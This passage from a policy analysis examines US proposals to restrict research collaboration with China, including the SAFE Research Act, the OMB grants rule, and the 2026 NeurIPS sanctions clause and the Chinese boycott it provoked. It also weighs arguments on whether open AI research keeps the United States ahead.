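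In an appendix, the committee answers the universities' arguments one by one. The universities say that restricting joint work is pointless when the results will be published anyway. The committee replied that a paper leaves out most of what scientists learn in doing the work, such as failed experiments, settings that took months to get right and laboratory tricks. Partners learn all this and see the results before anyone else. Some fundamental research later feeds into classified weapons programmes, so a partner in the early research may know a lot about the later work. The committee also asked why Chinese institutions would seek joint work so eagerly if it offered nothing beyond the published paper.

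I find no good answer to this in the universities' letter, and the

 argument does defeat the claim that restrictions are pointless. But unwritten knowledge passes in both directions. American partners learn from Chinese laboratories in the same way, and they learn more as those laboratories improve, which was the point of the "blindfold" argument.

The committee called the view that the United States gains more than China from collaboration "an assertion rather than an empirically established fact". It said those who want to keep collaborating should have to show that a Chinese partner supplied something specific and valuable that Americans could not have got at home or from an ally. In the committee's view, a gain for the United States would not be enough if China's military gained more.

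The committee's argument is persuasive for laboratories tied to China's military, because the government is paying for the research and doesn't have to take chances with a weapons institute. It is much weaker as a rule for all of science, because few researchers could prove that they needed a particular partner, even a British or Japanese one. The committee aimed most of its reply at people who defend unrestricted work with defence-linked institutions, which AAU and APLU do not. Its argument supports something closer to section 215 than to the SAFE Research Act.

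The committee has not measured what China gains from research ties either. Its evidence is largely prosecutions, settlements and Chinese policy documents, which show only that Beijing tries to exploit those ties. One of its main examples is Xiao-Hai Yan, a University of Delaware professor who worked on a NASA grant while holding Chinese posts that the university had not disclosed. The university settled with the Justice Department in 2024. Yan also led the scientific work on a Chinese radar satellite, but the committee could say only that the overlap raised questions about whether the American research had helped it.

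The 2024 study of NIH inquiries gives the academics some support. It found that output fell among scientists who had collaborators in China, which suggests that those ties had some value for American science. The committee demands proof that the same benefit was unavailable elsewhere, which the study can't provide.

### Narrower bills and agency bans

After the SAFE Research Act failed, its supporters turned to bans based on lists. In May 2026 Moolenaar introduced a bill to stop researchers who hold federal grants from working with any entity on a government restricted list. A similar text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), went to the House Rules Committee in June as a possible addition to the next defence bill.

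The June text dealt with several of the academics' complaints. It restricted what scientists could do with federal money and had no five-year look-back, so the chemist's 2024 paper would no longer matter. It exempted papers by collaborations of at least 25 authors or ten institutions, as well as the use of public data. Agencies could also grant waivers for scientific or public health purposes that scientists could not reasonably achieve otherwise. The text would still have barred a new paper with a colleague at a listed university.

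Submitting an amendment doesn't guarantee a vote on it. By mid-October the House had passed its 2027 defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Any research limits in either bill would have to survive the same kind of negotiation that removed the SAFE Research Act.

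The DETERRENT Act instead targets universities' foreign gifts and contracts, which they must already report under section 117 of the Higher Education Act if they are large. The bill would lower the reporting threshold, to zero for China and other countries of concern, and make universities obtain a waiver before signing contracts with those countries. FDD Action argues in its *Deterrent Act National Security Fact Sheet* (2026) that publishing the terms would show what foreign governments ask for in return, including control over research topics and intellectual property. AAU warned that the bill would make international research harder, as Agarwal reported in *House Committee Approves Bill That Would Negatively Impact Productive International Research Collaborations*. The House passed the bill by 241 votes to 169 in March 2025, but supporters were still campaigning for it in April 2026.

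Agencies can set conditions on their own grants without waiting for Congress. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, said it would replace case-by-case approval with a full ban on work with restricted entities and their employees. The ban on working with employees matters most to academics, since it would cover the former student in the example if the student's university were on a list.

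The Pentagon went further that autumn, ordering 30 universities to review their ties with foreign institutions or risk losing federal funding. Some cut ties in response, as Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*. A ban based on lists also grows whenever officials add names. In October Moolenaar asked the Pentagon to restrict funding for research with another 58 Chinese schools and 62 laboratories, according to AsiaOne's *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools* (2026).

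### The OMB grants rule

The broadest proposal came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. On 29 May 2026, OMB and 41 grantmaking agencies published a draft rule to replace the rules for all federal grants. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) describes the main limits on foreign work.

One provision would stop grantees from spending federal award money on collaboration with whole countries, including foreign adversaries, "countries of particular concern" and any country subject to sanctions or restrictions related to national security, defence or intelligence. Exceptions would require a law expressly allowing the work or a political appointee's approval. With the same exceptions, the rule would also stop agencies from making grants directly to foreign organisations, which could still take part as subcontractors.

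Another provision would have agencies design research programmes on a "domestic-first" basis. Before approving work abroad, officials would consider whether it offered resources not reasonably available in the United States and whether it was likely to strengthen American science. Moolenaar's committee wanted a similar test for joint work with China, but this one would apply to every country.

OMB cited the Wolf Amendment as a precedent, but its proposal is much broader. The Wolf Amendment allows NASA to join projects that include China as long as other countries also take part. OMB's proposed rule would cover those projects too.

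| | Wolf Amendment | SAFE Research Act | June 2026 amendment | OMB grants rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money covered | NASA and White House science office | Research awards to university scientists; Pentagon money for universities | All federal awards | Federal grants and cooperative agreements |
| Partners covered | China and Chinese-owned companies | "Hostile" entities linked to four countries | Listed entities and people associated with them | Whole countries |
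| Projects with many countries | Allowed | No exemption | Large co-authored papers exempt | Covered |
| Exceptions | Congress or FBI certification | Senior agency official | Agency head | Law or political appointee |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Dropped in December 2025 | Submitted in June 2026 | Blocked until 11 December |

Cole Donovan, a former White House science official now at the campaign group Stand Up for Science, told Zhang that the rule might apply to allies too, because the Biden administration had placed semiconductor export restrictions on 17 European Union countries. He also expected universities to avoid foreign work rather than ask for exceptions. His group argued that one Chinese researcher in a consortium could force every federally funded American to leave it, and that the rule could end grants for American work at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle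 accelerator near Geneva. These are opponents' interpretations of a draft, and political appointees could exempt such projects. But a later appointee might withdraw an exemption, so a physicist planning a ten-year experiment couldn't rely on one.

The rule also fits badly with NSDD-189, because that directive's exception is for statutes and the OMB rule would be a regulation.

More than 300 science, policy and education organisations asked OMB for more time to comment, Zhang reported. Their request is weak evidence of their views on China, because the rule would also let political appointees override peer reviewers and let agencies end grants when their priorities change. Those provisions would affect every grantee, including the many who have never worked with anyone abroad.

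### The block that expires on 11 December

Members of both parties objected to the rule, and by early August senators were trying to pause it through a funding bill, according to Kovac's *U.S. lawmakers push to put controversial OMB research grant rules on hold*. President Trump signed the resulting stopgap law on 2 September. Section 157 bars OMB from finalising the rule, or anything substantially similar, through 11 December 2026, according to CRS's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026).

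The block on the proposed grants rule applies to OMB, and some agencies have been writing parts of the rule into their own policies. *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from the American Institute of Biological Sciences, reported that NSF, by contrast, had removed the provisions that rested solely on OMB's proposal from its draft guidance after thousands of comments. This may not affect NSF's planned ban on work with restricted entities, which the agency could justify on other grounds. In November a coalition of research, university, nonprofit and local government groups asked Congress to intervene against the other agencies.

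Congress had not extended the block by early December. Government funding was due to run out on the same day as the block, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that lawmakers were discussing another stopgap to February or March. Senator Mike Rounds said the stopgap might include some "anomalies", or special provisions, and a longer block could be one of them. But *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, a genetics society's appeal, says that none of the proposed funding bills contained an extension of the block.

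If the block lapses, OMB can finalise the rule from 12 December, and grantees could then challenge it in court. OMB relies mainly on a 1990 law that lets it set financial management requirements for the executive branch. CRS found no federal court decision on whether that power extends to universities.

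## AI conferences and the claim that openness keeps the United States ahead

The bans on joint research would mostly work through federal grants. AI researchers faced a different kind of restriction in March 2026, when the organisers of a leading conference briefly excluded several Chinese companies because of US sanctions, although no law required them to.

Conferences matter more in AI than in most sciences. An AI researcher's conference paper is normally the final publication, reviewed by other researchers as a journal article would be, whereas a biologist usually presents early results at a conference and publishes in a journal later. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest, received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025, up from just under 9,500 in 2020, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.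 Companies also recruit there. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reported that visitors to the booth of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, at the 2025 meeting in San Diego included a graduate student from Toronto.

American sanctions had disrupted peer review before. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on its Entity List. The IEEE, an engineering society based in New York that publishes journals and runs conferences, then told its editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers. Chinese scientists protested, and the society lifted the restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified that the export rules did not require it.

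### The NeurIPS sanctions clause

NeurIPS released its 2026 handbook for authors and reviewers on 23 March. The foundation that runs the conference said in the handbook that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned entities, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a search tool run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC).

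That tool searches several sanctions lists at once. The strictest is the list of Specially Designated Nationals, with whom Americans may do almost no business. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026) explained that officials use it mainly against terrorist groups and criminal organisations. Another list restricts trade in the shares of companies linked to China's military or surveillance industries, but does not cover academic papers. The database included dozens of Chinese entities, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, so the clause seemed to ban these entities' employees and anyone who wrote papers with them.

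On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF), the professional society for Chinese computer scientists, asked researchers in its field to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and not to submit papers to it. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, the CCF also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences if the organisers did not quickly correct the mistake. Researchers at Tencent and Alibaba publicly declined to review, according to the online commentary *When politics invades the lab* (2026). On 26 March Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that she would not review either, though the policy did not affect her.

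On 27 March, the largest Chinese body to act, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), ended funding for scholars to attend that year's NeurIPS. Its *Statement* (2026) moved the money to Chinese conferences, or to foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. CAST would also no longer count NeurIPS 2026 papers as major achievements when scientists applied for its own projects, but it would still recognise a paper's influence if the relevant Chinese society had evaluated it fairly.

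The organisers apologised the same day. NeurIPS (2026) explained that the link covered far more restrictions than the foundation had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. It narrowed the policy to the list of Specially Designated Nationals. An April version of the handbook cut the eligibility section to one line referring readers to State Department guidelines. An author at a Chinese company could not have learned much from that line, especially as the Treasury maintains the sanctions lists in question.

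The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that CAST had kept its position after the apology, and that national scientific bodies, including CAST, had asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive. The CCF had threatened to act only if NeurIPS did not change course, and it doesn't seem to have carried out the threat. In June, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's page *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)* still listed NeurIPS in the CCF's top rank, though universities don't always update such pages promptly.

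### Who secured the reversal

US academics objected mostly as individuals, and on a smaller scale than in the Stanford letters against the China Initiative. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, told The Transmitter that the policy as first worded would have been "pointless and self-destructive". Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois declined to review for the first time since 2020, according to an AI-generated summary of Caixin's report.

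Chinese institutions had much more leverage. NeurIPS depends on thousands of volunteer reviewers, and China had become its largest source of papers in 2025. A boycott by even half of the authors and reviewers from China would have damaged the conference badly. The CCF's call and the resignations probably made the organisers move quickly.

They could move so quickly only because the law had never required the wider ban. If Congress had barred American conferences from reviewing Huawei's papers, the foundation would have had to comply despite any boycott by Chinese scientists. No official in Washington had to change anything, so the episode is poor evidence that academics can change government policy. It is better evidence of overcompliance, where institutions restrict more than the law does because lawyers prefer to be safe. A computer science professor at a leading American public university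 told The Wire China that everyone in the field "tends to overreact" for this reason.

Some researchers proposed moving the conference out of American reach. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born physicist at King's College London, has never attended NeurIPS, partly because US visas are so hard to get. He would be happy to see conferences leave the United States, and Zador agreed. But the 2026 meeting was already planned for Sydney, and the clause still applied because the foundation is American. The foundation itself would have to move to escape US sanctions law.

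Sanctions law may also allow conferences to do more than their lawyers assume. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, and IEEE journals could keep reviewing and copyediting work from Iran and Cuba. Roudi suggested that NeurIPS should at least tell researchers whether it had asked OFAC for exemptions.

### Chinese researchers and the December conference

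In April a former area chair (a senior reviewer who oversees the judging of papers) told The Wire China that many Chinese colleagues had decided not to submit papers to NeurIPS 2026 because they feared that people at home would consider it "politically incorrect" and that their careers would suffer. It is not yet known how many Chinese researchers submitted papers or travelled to the conference. The main meeting was due to open in Sydney on 6 December, with satellites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December.

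The size of the programme suggests that most did submit. China Science Daily's *AI顶会正在悄然改变* (2026), citing Nature, reported that authors were to present nearly 8,000 papers, more than 13 times as many as ten years before. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers for its main track in 2025. The two totals may not cover the same tracks, but such growth would be surprising if the conference's largest group of authors had stayed away.

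Researchers at Chinese institutions also continued to hold roles at NeurIPS 2026. Yisen Wang of Peking University was a tutorial chair, and Tie-Yan Liu, who runs the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, was to give an invited talk. According to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), Liu was the first invited speaker at the main venue to hold a post at a university or research institute in mainland China.

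The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) offers a rough comparison. The CCF had downgraded it from A to B in its rankings, which Chinese universities use in promotions. Chinese authors still sent more than 4,000 papers to the August 2026 meeting in Bremen, over 60 percent of the total, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Fewer came in person than registered, and the reporter heard that German visa refusals were a large part of the reason. A lower rank is a much milder deterrent than a political boycott, though, so Chinese submissions to NeurIPS could have fallen more.

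### Open exchange and talent

AI academics defend openness with several arguments, and the best supported is that American AI depends on researchers from China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that in studies of top AI papers, authors originally from China contributed at least as much to American AI output as authors from the United States. Losing researchers from China would therefore harm American AI more than most other fields.

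Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University and the 2025 communications chair of NeurIPS, told The Wire China that "the chilling effect is real". Ren said colleagues worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. The professor at the public university said it had become very hard to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. One department's experience can't show a national trend, and Chinese students have better options at home than they did ten years ago, but American AI laboratories would most like to recruit from these two universities.

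The opposing worry, in the Carnegie Endowment's words, is that the United States may be training researchers who will build up "its top geopolitical rival". The high stay rate in Carnegie's data suggests that this was a small problem for researchers who were already established. Conferences are a harder case than doctoral programmes because they let Chinese companies recruit directly from American universities. ByteDance was a prominent sponsor and recruiter in San Diego. An open conference draws researchers to whichever employer makes the best offer, which won't always be an American one.

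### Learning from Chinese work

Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Chinese and Western researchers learn from each other. He told The Wire China that Western researchers invented the neural network design behind today's AI models, but that innovations from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models have since changed other practices in the industry. He expects "a massive loss" if researchers split into geographical camps.

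There is a lot of Chinese work to learn from. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analysed every paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2024 and 2025. They found that China had overtaken all other regions as the conference's largest contributor and was still growing fastest. Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top institution. Across computing as a whole, authors based in China led 40 percent of the roughly 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, double the figure for 2020.

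A supporter of restrictions can accept all this and reply that Americans can read Chinese papers and download Chinese models without working with anyone in China, as they mostly do already. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 3 percent, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. WIRED considered this a surprising amount of cooperation between rivals, but it is a small share given that the two countries produce more of the conference's papers than any others.

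The share was probably higher in the past. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019. That was soon after the China Initiative began but also just before the pandemic, and Chinese researchers have since gained many more potential partners at home. Her finding doesn't show which of these contributed most to the decline.

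Because there are so few joint papers, the United States would directly lose little published AI research if joint work were banned. A ban would also block little of the AI knowledge that reaches China, because most of it comes from papers anyone can read. The House Select Committee's point about unwritten knowledge holds for AI too, since getting a large training run to work takes a lot of it. But the point applies much less to people who attend the same conference than to partners who work closely together for months.

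The original NeurIPS clause is hard to defend even on the committee's terms. It would have stopped Huawei's researchers from publishing at the conference but left the company free to read everyone else's papers. Huawei would have lost reviewers' comments and some contacts, and American researchers would not have seen its results unless it had published them elsewhere.

### Whether openness helps the United States more

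Even if Americans learn from China, that doesn't prove openness keeps the United States ahead, because China might learn more from the United States. Rao's argument is about progress in the field as a whole. Zador's word "self-destructive" comes closer to the claim about relative advantage, but he gave no figures to support it.

Google researchers published the transformer, the design Rao had in mind, at NeurIPS in 2017, and every Chinese company that builds language models has used it since. Supporters of restrictions can fairly say that this helped a rival a great deal. But OpenAI used it too, and the American industry that grew up around it still makes the strongest models. Publishing the transformer did not end the United States' lead, though nobody knows how large that lead would be if Google had kept the design secret.

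Shares of papers give a mixed picture. At the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another of the field's main meetings, the two countries were almost mirror images, according to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026):

| Share of author affiliations, ICLR 2026 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Papers shown as posters | about 40% | about 30% |
| Papers chosen for talks | about 30% | about 40% |

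Only about 4 percent of papers earn a talk. Relative to their shares of posters, the United States earned nearly 1.8 times as many talks as China. Talks reflect the taste of reviewers and organisers, so they are an imperfect measure of quality. Still, after decades in which both countries published openly, China leads in volume and the United States leads in the papers that the field rates most highly. This is consistent with the academics' claim that openness keeps the United States ahead, but also with openness having helped China to catch up.

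The best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by some months, and a published method that saves a Chinese company three of those months could be worth a lot to it. This is the strongest reason to think AI differs from chemistry or physics, where a few months rarely matter as much.

Keeping Chinese authors out of conferences would do little to protect an American lead of months. Papers for the December 2026 NeurIPS meeting were due in early May, and the conference lets authors post preprints in the meantime, so a Chinese engineer can read about a new American method months before anyone presents it. To protect such a lead, the government would have to stop Americans from publishing, which under NSDD-189 would mean classifying the research if it is federally funded. Neither the SAFE Research Act nor the OMB grants rule would have kept a paper by a purely American team secret.

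Military use is a separate concern. The NeurIPS handbook rules out research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". Few authors would describe their work that way, and general methods for recognising objects or planning routes can be used in weapons as easily as in delivery robots. Avoiding working with Chinese universities would do little to prevent this, since weapons laboratories can get the methods from published papers.

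### Rival conferences

There is more direct evidence for the fear that exclusion will push China to build its own institutions, because CAST began moving in that direction within days. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote on the social network Xiaohongshu that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others". Marina Zhang's data show that research networks are already splitting into one cluster around China and another around the United States.

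If the best Chinese work moved to conferences in China, Americans would find it harder to follow, and American universities would lose a place to meet Chinese students. Some people in Washington might accept those losses to slow China down, but separate conferences alone seem unlikely to slow it much, because China would still have access to whatever Americans published.

The academics' case is weaker when it blames American restrictions for the separation. CAST is an official body with its own reasons to want strong Chinese conferences, and it kept its boycott after NeurIPS had apologised and withdrawn the wider ban. Beijing might have promoted Chinese conferences whatever the handbook contained. A new conference also can't easily match the prestige that makes a NeurIPS paper valuable to a young researcher, and the IJCAI submissions suggest that Chinese scientists don't simply follow official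 rankings. American restrictions probably speed up the separation, but it is unclear by how much.

### What companies already keep secret

Much of the most valuable American AI research never reaches a conference. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training methods, citing competition and safety. Other leading US companies now withhold much of what they know about building their best models, and have stronger models they have not released. DeepSeek, by contrast, published a detailed account of how it trained R1 and let anyone download the model.

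This secrecy weakens the case for restricting universities. Professors can't pass on company training methods they don't know, and few university laboratories can afford to train a model of that size themselves. If the Chinese government wants those methods, it has more reason to target the companies' staff and computers than conference presentations.

Universities can claim less credit for the American lead in AI models where that lead comes from unpublished company research and huge spending on computing. In those cases, open university science contributes indirectly, through ideas that companies build on years later and through the researchers they hire.
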